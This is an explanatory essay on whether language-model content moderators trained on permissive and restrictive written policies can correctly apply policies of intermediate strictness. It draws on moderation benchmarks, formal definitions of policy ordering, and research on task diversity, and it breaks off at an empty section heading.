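# Can a language model trained on permissive and restrictive policies apply the policies in between?

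## Models that apply a written policy

Online platforms and the companies that run chat assistants use written policies to set out which content or answers they allow. A policy may be a single sentence or tens of thousands of words. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky has 3,014 words, X's has 9,412, TikTok's has 10,643 and Meta's has 26,298. People cannot check every post against such a policy, so platforms leave much of the sorting to software.

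Some moderation software now uses language models that take a written policy as input. The operator supplies the policy and a post, and the model returns a verdict on whether the post violates the policy. Some chat assistants similarly receive a written safety setting and have to answer within it. This approach is attractive because one model could apply many policies, lenient and strict, including policies written after it was trained.

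### Classifiers with fixed definitions

A classifier is a program that assigns each item one of a few labels, here "violating" or "allowed". OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the older design, in which a company labels thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content according to its policy and trains a model to reproduce the labels. The policy is not part of the model's input, so the model learns the rule indirectly, from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

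Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a large body of general text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on the labelled examples, adjusting its numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are language models fine-tuned to recognise a set list of harms, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls them "prebaked". They are fixed-taxonomy classifiers, which means they work from definitions of harm set in training. An operator can change the definitions in Llama Guard's input, but models of this kind do not adapt easily to rules outside their training.

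A classifier that never sees the policy is hard to update when the rules change. Suppose a platform used to remove every post that contained a certain slur and now wants to exempt posts in which people describe having been called it. The old rule exists only in the classifier's parameters, so nobody can change it by editing a sentence. Someone has to find the affected posts in the training data and relabel them, and then the developer must retrain and redeploy the classifier. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, says the relabelling alone takes weeks or even months. He has run trust and safety at OpenAI and co-founded Zentropi, which develops models that apply a written policy, so he has an interest in how the two approaches compare.

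A single revision can affect a great many labels. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, assembled 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu to study hostility between men and women, and one change of policy altered the correct label of 10,000 of them. A classifier that was right about every post before the change would be wrong about one in five after it. (They built the collection to study policy changes, so the share in an ordinary feed may well be smaller.)

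### The policy as input

A policy-conditioned model receives the policy as part of its input and is meant to base its decision on that text. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the documentation of a model released in May 2026, gives an input format with three parts: an instruction to answer 1 if the content meets any of the policy's criteria and 0 otherwise, the policy, and the content. The model outputs only that digit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also takes a policy and content as inputs, but it produces written reasoning before the verdict.

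OpenAI gives the example of a video-game forum that wants to sort posts about cheating. An invented case for such a forum:

> Policy: Answer 1 if the post explains how to cheat in an online game, or where to get software that does it. Answer 0 if the post only complains about cheaters, reports a ban or discusses how games detect cheating.
>
> Post: "Lost three matches tonight to someone with an aimbot. Does anyone ever get banned for this?"
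>
> Expected label: 0

An aimbot is a program that aims a player's weapon automatically. The post names cheating software, so a classifier trained on a stricter forum's labels would probably flag it. This forum's policy allows the post because it is a complaint. If the owner replaces the policy with "Answer 1 if the post mentions cheating software in any way", the expected label becomes 1, although the post and the model are the same.

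Policies in real use are longer and more regular in form. The template in *CoPE-A*, which Zentropi published with its first model in 2024, has an overview, definitions of terms, notes on treating ambiguous language and, for each label, separate lists of what it includes and excludes. Changing a rule mostly means editing those two lists.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers measure how well a model applies a policy by comparing its labels with reference labels, usually made or checked by people, for the same posts under the same policy. Two important measures are precision, the share of flagged posts that violate the policy, and recall, the share of violating posts that the model flagged.

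Take 1,000 posts of which 50 violate the policy. A model flags 40 posts, and 30 of those are real violations. Its precision is 30/40 = 0.75 and its recall is 30/50 = 0.60. The usual summary is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them. Accuracy would be a poor guide here, because a model that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate, while the model above, which makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 posts, is 97% accurate. Precision and recall can also differ widely. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Majumdar and colleagues measured a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12 for Bluesky's own moderation system, giving an F1 of 0.22. Everything the system flagged was a violation, but it missed nearly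 nine in ten violations.

All three numbers depend on the policy. Suppose the platform adopts a stricter policy, under which 200 of the 1,000 posts are violations, including all 40 that the model flags. If the model still flags the same 40, its precision rises to 1.00, its recall falls to 0.20 and its F1 falls to 0.33.

A classifier trained on a fixed taxonomy tends to do poorly on another platform, even when that platform's policy is added to the input. On the random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues found an F1 of 0.14 for Llama Guard and 0.44 for the general-purpose model that Meta fine-tuned to make it. Supplying Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap, so fine-tuning for safety had apparently made the model worse at following other policies. Zentropi reports a similar pattern from its own tests with user-supplied policies, where the average F1 was 0.52 for Llama Guard 4, 0.58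 for ShieldGemma and 0.76 for Gemma 4, a general model without Zentropi's fine-tuning. Gemma 4 is also newer and larger than ShieldGemma, so comparing those two isolates the effect of safety fine-tuning less well than comparing Llama Guard with the model it was made from.

So a model can accept a policy as input without following it. Developers call a model "steerable" if its decisions follow the policy it is given.

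### Who wants a steerable model

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoPE* that a social network, a marketplace for gig work and an online tutoring service need different rules, and that a platform funded by advertising may remove content that antagonises advertisers, while a community-run site gives more weight to whether its members feel welcome. Reddit, Mastodon and Bluesky let their communities make some of the rules, so a single service may need many policies at once. A company that operates in several countries may want a policy for each region, and with a steerable model it would not have to maintain a separate classifier for each policy.

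Another reason to use these models is that small platforms rarely have the staff to label data and train a classifier. Without their own classifier, they inherit definitions that another company chose for its own purposes. ROOST, a non-profit that distributes open safety tools, promotes "bring your own policy" models largely for this reason. It also collects ready-made policies, since a small team may not have a tested one.

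Speed also matters. In January 2026, while users of the chatbot Grok were producing sexualised images of real people, Willner built a labeler for such requests in about an hour. He said he had tried it on only one set of examples and expected it to do somewhat worse on others. OpenAI describes a slower process, in which it often launches a new model under stricter policies and revises them as it learns the risks in actual use. An operator that relaxes its rules in steps like this will need many policies between its strictest and its most lenient.

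Operators of chat assistants also want to avoid responses that most lists of harms don't cover, such as a recipe that offends a vegan. In the 2026 version of *PAM*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues built tests for four of these operator requirements: answers fit for children under 13, respect for a vegan diet, sensitivity to a regional culture, and limits on medical advice.

Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that the same ability would also be useful to a censor. They cite a Freedom House count of at least 21 countries whose laws require or encourage platforms to use machine learning against disfavoured political, social and religious speech.

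### Training a filter for the policy instead

An operator with one settled policy can fine-tune a small filter on it and does not need a model that can apply any policy. Fatehkia and colleagues propose generating the training data from the policy itself. For each rule, language models write user questions that might involve the rule, and other models write answers that comply with it and answers that break it. The violating answers come from models without safety training, because ordinary assistants often refuse to write them. A panel of language models then scores each answer from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (full compliance), and the average becomes the training label. People review some of the intermediate steps but do not label any data. The resulting 2-billion-parameter filter gives a separate score for each of 17 rules.

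Neither design was clearly more accurate on the four tests labelled by human annotators. A yes-or-no version of the filter had a higher F1 than the best policy-conditioned model for the vegan policy (0.88 against 0.82) and cultural sensitivity (0.54 against 0.46), but a lower F1 for children (0.63 against 0.69) and medical advice (0.78 against 0.82). The filter was much faster, partly because it is smaller. It took about 0.01 seconds per item, while the policy-conditioned models took between 0.05 and 1.17 seconds.

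The operator can no longer change the policy by editing text. The policy is back in the model's parameters, so adding a rule requires generating new data and training again, even if software does most of the labour. Fatehkia and colleagues accept this because, in their view, deployed policies seldom change. Willner argues for the opposite design on the premise that policies have to change constantly. Fatehkia and colleagues are probably right about an assistant for children with a settled brief, and Willner is probably right about a social network that meets new forms of abuse every month. For complex risks, OpenAI itself still sees a place for dedicated classifiers, which can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard when trained on tens of thousands of good labels.

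Lu and colleagues' system keeps a library of 40,000 labelled precedents. It retrieves the 16 most similar to a new post and labels the post by a vote among those that are similar enough. The operator can change the policy by relabelling precedents, without retraining the model, but somebody has to decide which labels to change.

An operator who uses a trained filter or a library of precedents prepares data for each policy, including those of intermediate strictness. A policy-conditioned model has to apply a policy without data prepared for it. Its developer could not cover every policy in advance, because a text with twenty clauses, each of which a platform may keep or drop, has more than a million versions. The developer must train on a small selection and rely on the model to generalise to the rest.

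### The claim about policies in between

Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE, the first of Zentropi's models, on policies that contradict one another, from highly permissive to extremely restrictive. They write that the model "learns to generalize to any intermediate position". Their example is a pair of hate-speech policies, one prohibiting even microaggressions against many groups and the other prohibiting only violent threats against a few. They claim that a model trained on both will faithfully apply any policy between them, without training on each variation.

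The word "any" includes very different kinds of policy. Suppose the gaming forum's strictest policy blocks every mention of cheating and its most lenient one blocks only links to cheating software. One policy between the two blocks links and instructions but allows complaints. Another allows instructions but blocks links and any complaint that names another player. The first seems moderately strict, while the second is an odd set of rules that some forum might still want, and a model that handles the first well could fail on the second. Before anyone can rely on the claim, "between" needs a definition that covers both policies, and an experiment has to distinguish a model that applies the written policy from one that has only learned to be more or less strict. It also matters which intermediate policies such a model is likely to get wrong, because an operator who writes one will have no labelled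 examples for detecting the failure.

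## When one policy lies between two others

"Between" is easier to define for decisions than for texts, because two policies can be worded quite differently and still lead to the same decisions. We can treat a policy as a function that takes an item, such as a post, and returns "allow" or "block". Each policy then corresponds to the set of items it blocks, regardless of its wording or length.

Policy Q is more restrictive than policy P if Q blocks everything P blocks, and more. Engineers who write access rules for computer systems apply the same idea to the requests that each policy allows. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) defines one policy as strictly more permissive than another when it accepts every request the other accepts, and more. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) compares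 two policies by checking whether each allows any request that the other denies. If neither does, the policies are equivalent. If only one does, that one is more permissive. If both do, the policies are incomparable, meaning that neither is stricter than the other, and they can't be ordered on a single scale from lenient to strict.

A restrictive extreme may block everything a permissive extreme blocks, and more. An intermediate policy then blocks everything the permissive extreme blocks and nothing the restrictive extreme allows. Its author can choose only how to treat the disputed items, which the restrictive extreme blocks and the permissive extreme allows.

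### One hundred posts

Suppose we number 100 posts from most to least severe. The permissive policy blocks posts 1 to 20 and the restrictive policy blocks posts 1 to 50, so the policies disagree only on posts 21 to 50. An intermediate policy can block or allow each of those 30 posts, so there are 2^30 = 1,073,741,824 intermediate policies, including the two extremes.

A single-scale policy blocks every post down to some point on the severity ranking, which here means posts 1 to n for some n from 20 to 50. Only 31 of the policies in between, or about one in 35 million, are single-scale. The others are cross-cutting, meaning they block some milder post while allowing a more severe one. For example, one blocks posts 1 to 20 and 36 to 50 but allows posts 21 to 35.

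The number of blocked posts doesn't show whether a policy is single-scale or cross-cutting. The cross-cutting policy just described blocks 35 posts, as does the single-scale policy that blocks posts 1 to 35, yet the two disagree on every disputed post. Of the 155,117,520 intermediate policies that block exactly 35 posts, only one is single-scale. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* counts differences in each direction separately, so they don't cancel out. Here, that method would count 15 posts blocked only by the cross-cutting policy and 15 blocked only by the single-scale one.

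Some published tests use only single-scale policies. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades each item as benign, low, moderate, high or extreme in severity. Its strict regime blocks everything except benign items, its moderate regime also allows low-severity items, and its loose regime blocks only high and extreme ones. The moderate regime lies between the other two, and moving the cut-off can never produce a cross-cutting policy. One of the paper's examples of varying strictness fits a single scale less well. The platform X allows consensually produced adult content if it is properly labelled, while some Reddit communities require posts suitable for a general audience. Adding a label changes X's decision about a picture without making the picture any less explicit.

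The ranking has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, any intermediate policy could be made single-scale by ranking the posts it blocks above the posts it allows. But no ranking can make two incomparable policies both single-scale, because the policy with the lower cut-off would block everything the other does.

### Stricter about conduct, or about groups

Most of the billion policies are arbitrary, and nobody would write a rule that blocks post 23 and allows post 24 for no reason. Written policies sort posts into kinds, but cross-cutting policies are still common because a policy can be strict in more than one respect.

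Chakrabarti and colleagues illustrate their claim with two hate-speech policies that differ in both the conduct they ban and the groups they protect. Suppose the permissive policy bans only threats, and only against three groups. The restrictive policy protects those three groups and seven more, and it bans threats, open insults and microaggressions (small slights, such as surprise that someone from the group is well spoken). Policy A bans only threats, but against all ten groups. Policy B bans all three kinds of conduct, but only against the original three groups. The 100 posts could then divide as follows.

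| Posts | Kind of post | Permissive | Policy A | Policy B | Restrictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Threat, one of the three groups | block | block | block | block |
| 21–26 | Threat, one of the other seven | allow | block | allow | block |
| 27–32 | Open insult, one of the three | allow | allow | block | block |
| 33–38 | Open insult, one of the other seven | allow | allow | allow | block |
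| 39–44 | Microaggression, one of the three | allow | allow | block | block |
| 45–50 | Microaggression, one of the other seven | allow | allow | allow | block |
| 51–100 | No attack on any group | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| | **Posts blocked** | 20 | 26 | 32 | 50 |

Both A and B lie between the extremes. A blocks six posts that B allows, and B blocks twelve that A allows, so neither is stricter, although B blocks more posts in total. On the ranking in the table, A is single-scale and B is cross-cutting, because B blocks microaggressions against the three groups but allows threats against the other seven. If the ranking put every attack on the three groups above every attack on the others, B would be single-scale and A cross-cutting.

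The five disputed kinds of post allow 32 policies that treat all posts of a kind alike. Suppose a reasonable policy never bans milder conduct against a group while allowing worse conduct against it, and never gives the other seven groups protection that the original three lack. Then only nine of the 32 policies are reasonable, including the two extremes. A single ranking of the five kinds has only six possible cut-offs, so at least three of the nine are cross-cutting whichever ranking the developer chooses.

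Rules in use have the same structure. Meta's *Hateful conduct* divides attacks into two tiers by severity. It protects people from both tiers on grounds such as race, religion and disability, but protects migrants and refugees only from the more severe one. It also bans insults about mental characteristics, except allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. Meta therefore allows a user to call gay people mentally ill but not to say the same of a religious group. A ranking of insults by content alone could not reproduce that rule.

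British criminal law offers a simpler case. For racial hatred, the *Public Order Act 1986* covers threatening, abusive or insulting words if the speaker intends to stir up hatred or is likely to do so. For religion and sexual orientation, provisions that Parliament later added for England and Wales cover only threatening words, and only if the speaker intends to stir up hatred. The law lies between one that applied the narrow rule to all three grounds and one that applied the broad rule to all three. It is also cross-cutting on any ranking that puts abuse above insult, because it covers insulting words that stir up racial hatred but not abusive words that stir up religious hatred. According to the International Network for Hate Studies' *Hate crime law reform in England and Wales*, a recent reform bill did not take up these offences.

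### Paraphrases, vague rules and exceptions

Two texts that always lead to the same decisions count as one policy under the definition by outcomes. This definition is easy to apply to access rules. *AutoCedar* (2026), which covers rules written in the policy language Cedar, treats two versions as equivalent when they permit the same requests. Software can check this for all possible requests because every request has the same fields: who is asking, what they want to do, to which resource and in what context. If one policy doesn't include another, the software returns a request that the second permits and the first denies.

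Posts have no such fields, so people can only compare content policies by reasoning about the texts or by trying them on a sample. Two texts that agree on 100 posts may disagree on the next one. Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model reword each draft policy, then revised the draft until the labels under the two wordings matched with an F1 above 0.9. At an F1 of exactly 0.9, two wordings that each block 40 of the 100 posts have 36 blocked posts in common and disagree on eight. Neighbouring single-scale policies disagree on only one post, so two wordings accepted as the same policy can disagree more than two policies that are meant to differ.

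A vague text does not define a function. For example, "Prohibit offensive content about protected groups", from Chakrabarti and colleagues, leaves each reader to decide what is offensive, and readers who decide differently are in effect applying different policies. Someone has to settle how to read such a text before anyone can say whether it is intermediate.

Exceptions cause a more serious difficulty. Suppose a lax policy on nudity blocks only images of genitals, with no exceptions, and a strict policy blocks all nudity but exempts medical images. A clinic posts a leaflet that shows how to check for testicular cancer. The lax policy blocks the leaflet and the strict policy allows it, so the extremes are not nested. A policy between them would have to block the leaflet because the lax policy does, and allow it because the strict policy does. Under the definition, this one leaflet is enough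 to rule out every intermediate policy, although most people could easily suggest one.

A weaker definition can avoid this problem. Under it, a policy lies between two others if it agrees with them wherever they agree with each other. For nested extremes, this picks out the same policies as before. For the nudity policies, it allows a policy in between to either permit or block the leaflet. But it also counts a policy that blocks the leaflet and everything the strict policy blocks as lying in between, even though that policy is stricter than both extremes. It is cleaner to leave the reversed items out of the comparison, or to add the medical exception to the lax policy as well.

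A developer can avoid the problem by editing one text to make both extremes. Chakrabarti and colleagues made permissive variants by cutting or narrowing what a policy prohibits and by adding or widening exceptions, and made strict variants by doing the opposite. Read literally, variants made this way are nested, whereas policies from two different companies may well not be.

### Interpolation, recombination and extrapolation

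An intermediate policy can be similar to what a model was trained on or quite different from it. Kirk and colleagues (2021) draw useful distinctions between kinds of generalisation in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, often in a simulated environment. Zero-shot generalisation means handling a new environment without further training.

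Kirk and colleagues give the example of a program that trains in simulations with different friction and gravity. In some, friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1. In the others, gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with friction at 0.5 and gravity at 1 is interpolation, because it falls within the training conditions. If both are at 0.5, the program has trained on each value but never on the two together. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation; "recombination" is a shorter name for it. A test with friction at 0.2 is extrapolation, because the program never trained on a value that low. Interpolation also covers values in a gap between two training ranges, if the values have a natural order.

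A model trained only on the two hate-speech extremes has seen two cut-offs on a scale of conduct that runs from threats through open insults to microaggressions. A policy that bans threats and open insults against all ten groups has a cut-off between those two, so the model must interpolate to apply it. Policies A and B require recombination, because each combines the banned conduct from one extreme with the list of groups from the other.

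Groups have no natural order, and for unordered factors Kirk and colleagues count only the values seen in training as inside the range. Applying a policy that protects the original three groups and two of the other seven would therefore be extrapolation, because the model never saw that list in training. But the list can also be treated as ten separate yes-or-no entries, one for each group. The model has seen each of the seven both on and off the list, so the new list only recombines familiar entries. Which description fits better depends on how the model represents the list, and we can't determine that from the policy text alone.

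Some intermediate policies require extrapolation however the policies are described. For example, a policy could follow the permissive extreme but also block open insults against the ten groups when the post tags the person it insults. All its decisions lie between the extremes, but it requires extrapolation because neither extreme mentions tagging. A policy that protects military veterans, whom neither list includes, also requires extrapolation, but it is not intermediate because it blocks posts that the restrictive extreme allows.

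Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered factor to be easiest, followed by new combinations that involve an unordered factor, then extrapolation along an ordered factor, and finally extrapolation along an unordered one. Their ranking is for standard reinforcement learning, and they note that extrapolation needs something more, such as prior knowledge. A language model has plenty of prior knowledge, including about veterans and tagging, long before it is trained on a content policy, so the order of difficulty may not carry over.

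Kirk and colleagues' point about linked factors probably does carry over to policies. In the simulations, friction and gravity never change together, which they say makes new combinations much harder to handle. Training on two extremes has the opposite fault, because banned conduct and protected groups always change together, so the model never sees one change without the other. A developer can fix this by adding policies that differ in only one respect. Chakrabarti and colleagues did this for some subjects, with variants that removed a particular group from protection and left the rest of the text unchanged.

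### Whether texts have a middle

A policy-conditioned model receives its policy as text, so it would help to be able to tell from the text alone whether a policy is intermediate. This is possible when policies share a format. Suppose each policy lists inclusions and exclusions, and a post violates the policy if it matches at least one inclusion and no exclusions. Adding an inclusion or deleting an exclusion can then block more posts but never fewer. Suppose a third policy keeps all the permissive policy's inclusions and adds only inclusions from the restrictive one. If it also keeps all the restrictive policy's exclusions and adds only exclusions from the permissive one, its decisions must lie between those of the two policies.

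The reverse does not hold, since an intermediate policy may share no sentences with either extreme. The rule fails if the texts define their terms differently. A policy that copies its inclusions word for word but widens the definition of "attack" may block posts that the restrictive extreme allows.

Similar wording is therefore weak evidence of similar decisions. "Block insults, including those aimed at politicians" and "Block insults, except those aimed at politicians" differ by one word but lead to opposite decisions on every insult to a politician. In a cloud storage example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician starts with a rule that denies access to every file. Changing the field "Resource" to "NotResource" and listing some songs there makes the rule deny access to everything except those songs.

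They also tested whether policies with similar explanations allow the same requests. They had language models explain each of 587 access policies in plain English, rewrite the policy from that explanation alone, and then explain the rewritten version. For the reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer), the average similarity between the two explanations ranged from 91% to 96% across models. The rewritten policy allowed exactly the same requests as the original in 94% of cases for the best of these models, but in only 36% for the worst. Access policies are code, and a rewrite with one wrong file path fails this test, so the figures for content policies could be quite different. Length is also an unreliable sign of strictness, because policies of middling strictness are often longer than those at either extreme.

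## What the extremes can teach, and how to test it

Chakrabarti and colleagues argue, roughly, that a model can learn to apply intermediate policies if some posts appear in its training data more than once, with opposite labels. The same insult is a violation under a strict policy and allowed under a permissive one, so a model that looks only at the post cannot get both labels right. It has to read and use the policy, or in their words, "the only path to accuracy is strict policy adherence". They conclude that a model that can read policies can apply one that was not in its training data.

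The argument requires each policy to be clear enough that independent readers reach the same verdicts, since a vague one would let the model fall back on general ideas of what is offensive. The policies do not have to be sensible, and an odd list of protected groups even helps, because a model could not guess it.

### From opposite labels to reading

A model that ignores the policy can still score well, though not perfectly, when the extremes give some posts opposite labels. In the 100-post example, training on both extremes gives 200 pairs of a post and a policy. The extremes agree on 70 posts, so a model that looks only at the post can get all 140 of those pairs right. On each of the 30 disputed posts, it gets one label right and one wrong, whatever it answers. Its accuracy is 170/200 = 85%, and it can gain the remaining 15% only by using the policy. A developer can make the policy matter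 more by training mostly on disputed posts.

Opposite labels also don't guarantee that training will work. A model must use the policy text to fit such data, but it can fail to fit the data at all. In *DexJoCo* (2026), a model controlling a simulated robot was trained on instructions to enter a single digit from 1 to 5, but its output hardly varied with the instruction. When told to enter 4, it entered 4 only 11% of the time and 2 about 35% of the time. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a related problem with image classifiers in *PolicyShiftGuard*. Training on pairs in which one policy blocks an image and another allows it lowered their larger model's average F1 from 0.73 to 0.59. When they added a term to the training objective that directly compares the model's scores under the two policies, the F1 rose to 0.77.

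Even if training succeeds and the model uses the policy, it needs the policy's text only to tell which of the two training policies it was given. The word "microaggression" might appear in only one of them, or one might be longer. The model could learn a separate classifier for each policy and use that word or the length to switch between them. It would label all the training posts correctly, and probably most new posts under the same two policies, without using anything else in the policy's text.

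Training on more policies makes it harder for a model to recognise each policy and memorise what follows from it, but not by much at first. Identifying one policy out of twenty takes only about 4.3 bits, and twenty texts with different wording are easy to tell apart. Policies that differ in a single clause, like some of those in CoPE's training data, are more useful because the model can only distinguish them by that clause. Even then, it could memorise what follows from each version of the clause instead of learning what such clauses mean.

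Here, a model "reads" a policy if changing a clause changes the model's verdicts on the posts that the clause affects and on no others. A model could behave this way under familiar policies but not under new ones. The smaller of Song and colleagues' two models was 86.6% accurate under the kinds of policy it had trained on and 61.1% accurate under held-out ones, where guessing would score about 50%. People scored 88% on the familiar set and 90% on the held-out set, and Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, also did better on the held-out set, so the held-out policies were not harder in general. The gap therefore probably comes from what the smaller model learned in training. The larger model had a smaller gap, with accuracies of 86.3% and 69.9%.

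### Four rules that fit the same training data

At least four rules would reproduce every label in a training set made from the two extremes. They give different verdicts only on policies outside that set.

One way to fail is to copy the nearest extreme, applying whichever training policy the new one most resembles. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the equivalent failure in a simpler setting, where a model given a new task solves the closest training task instead. For some policies it isn't clear which extreme is nearest. Policy B, from the table of 100 posts, has the same three protected groups as the permissive extreme and the same list of banned conduct as the restrictive one.

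A model could also estimate a single level of strictness for each policy from signs in the text, such as a long list of banned conduct or few exceptions. It would then block every post above the matching point on its own ranking. If its ranking and estimates are good, it will apply all 31 single-scale policies correctly. An experimenter who tested it only on those would conclude that it could apply intermediate policies in general.

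Another possibility is that the model keeps the standard of harm it learned in earlier training and makes small adjustments to it. Training on the extremes teaches it when to depart from that standard, but it departs too little when given an unfamiliar policy. For example, Policy B allows threats against seven of the ten groups, but this model would probably block them anyway.

The last rule, and the one developers want, is to read the clauses. The model works out what the post does and to whom, then checks this against what the policy includes and excludes. Only this rule gives the right verdicts for both cross-cutting and single-scale policies.

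All four rules fit the training data, so training accuracy can't show which one a model has learned. The model learns whichever rule is easiest for it to acquire, and for a language model that depends heavily on what it could already do before training.

### What a pretrained model can already do

The best reply to these objections is that a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text what "except", "only" and "including" mean, and it can follow many instructions without further training. Training on two hate-speech policies only has to stop it from ignoring the policy text, and opposite labels may be enough for that.

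Two results give this view some support. *VerIF* (2025) reports on a model trained to obey five types of constraint on its answers: length, keywords, format, content and style. The model also improved on most types that were not in its training data, though less than on those that were. In Zentropi's tests, Gemma 4 applied users' policies fairly well without Zentropi's fine-tuning.

But a model that can read instructions may not rely on them. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained one model on full task definitions and another on definitions that only listed the permitted answers, or on no definition at all if the task had free-form answers. The two did almost equally well on new tasks. On classification tasks, a model trained on one example per task chose the right answer 43% of the time, compared with 42.6% for random guessing among the permitted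 answers. Most of the apparent progress in following instructions came from learning the form of the answer.

Kung and Peng point out that pretrained models may already understand instructions to a degree their experiments did not examine. They also tested Alpaca, a model trained on 52,000 varied instructions. Cutting down the definitions lowered its score on writing tasks from 44 to 35, so it was using them, but its score on classification fell only from 45 to 42. Content moderation is a classification task with two permitted answers, so a model can get many of them right by guessing.

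Models can also follow familiar instructions much better than new ones of the same general kind. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) report that many models scored above 80% on a popular test built from 25 templates, such as "use at most N sentences", but leading models of the time scored below 50% on 58 new constraints. Training on a wider set of constraints raised one 8-billion-parameter model's score on the new ones from 26% to 45%.

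Another of their experiments kept the template the same and changed only the number. For example, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences was tested on limits of 1 to 20. It did consistently worse than models whose training range covered the test values. The training range mattered even though any language model can presumably understand "at most 12 sentences". This test required extrapolation, and a value between two practised ones may well be easier.

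The reply is probably right that a pretrained model needs far less training than the argument from opposite labels assumes. If the model could already apply intermediate policies, training on the extremes did not teach it to, so an experiment has to test the model both before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at following policies, as it apparently did with Llama Guard.

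### How many policies are enough

Researchers have mostly studied the effect of the number of training tasks in small models trained from scratch, where they control everything in the training data. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers, the type of network that underlies current language models, to predict one number from eight others. Each task had its own hidden set of eight weights. The model received up to 16 worked examples and had to infer the weights from them. If only the M training tasks existed, the best estimate of the weights would be a blend:

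ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M

Here w₁ is the set of weights for the first training task, p₁ is the probability, given the examples, that they came from that task, and so on. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved almost exactly like this blend and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards a general method that works for any weights. The decisive change came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that range, more data for each task pushed the model towards the blend, while above it, more data pushed the model towards the general method. Larger models needed more tasks, presumably because they can memorise more.

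A blend of this kind would be of little use for applying the policies in between. Suppose a model gives weight 0.4 to the restrictive extreme and 0.6 to the permissive one. The restrictive extreme blocks every disputed post and the permissive extreme blocks none, so all 30 disputed posts get the same score, 0.4. With one cut-off for all posts, the model must either block all 30 or allow all 30, just as one of the extremes does.

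Adding single-scale policies to the training set improves the blend, but if every training policy is single-scale on the same ranking, blending can't produce a cross-cutting policy, however many policies the set contains. Any training policy that blocks a post also blocks all the more severe ones, so a milder post can never get a higher score than a more severe one. Wherever the model sets the cut-off, the result is another single-scale policy.

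Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found that the same small transformers used different methods for familiar and new tasks. The models handled training tasks by mixing their internal representations of those tasks. They handled new tasks through a largely separate part of their internal representation, which appeared only when the training tasks were diverse enough. A model's success on familiar policies is therefore weak evidence about how it will handle new ones.

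In those experiments the model had to infer the task from examples, whereas a policy states the task outright. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, gave models explicit instructions, each to replace a certain string of letters with another in a given sequence. They kept the training set at a million examples and varied the number of different instructions. Models trained on fewer than 300 instructions never generalised to new ones, even with thousands of examples of each, while those trained on 1,000 or more always did. The change came abruptly at around 400. *Only-IF* (2024) later reported thresholds in the same range.

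The kind of instruction mattered as well as the number. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models only on strings with a regular pattern, such as letters repeated several times in a row. These models could apply new instructions with the same degree of repetition, but had zero accuracy on less regular strings. Training on three kinds of pattern together fixed this, provided there were enough instructions. By analogy, a hundred policies that differ only in strictness may teach a model no more about cross-cutting policies than two would.

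Goddard and colleagues measured this second kind of diversity. They used a prediction problem like the one Raventós and colleagues had studied, with ten weights, and treated each task as a point on a sphere. Training tasks came from a cap of varying size around one pole. When the cap reached less than about 120° from the pole, the models did well inside it and worse outside. Beyond about 120°, they did equally well over the whole sphere, including the part left out of the training data. Both kinds of diversity were necessary, because models trained on too few tasks memorised them and models trained on many similar tasks generalised only to others like them. A training set made from a permissive and a restrictive policy varies widely in one direction, but it contains very few tasks and doesn't vary in any other direction.

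The exact thresholds don't carry over to content policies, because the small models began with no knowledge of language and a pretrained model should need fewer examples to learn what a policy is. But the general pattern does seem to hold for pretrained models. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the replacement. With few instructions, it learned only to return the sentence unchanged when the word was absent. With more, it learned the whole task. In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to use software tools. Adding variety to the tasks improved performance with unfamiliar tasks and tools more than adding data did, even when the varied set was only a quarter of the size.

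The most relevant result is less encouraging. *UniGuard* (2026) added written safety policies to the training data of a small safety classifier. The classifier's score on new examples from the same collection of policies rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but it improved little on two other tests, so the added policies helped mainly with policies of a similar kind.

### Scoring the rules on one hundred posts

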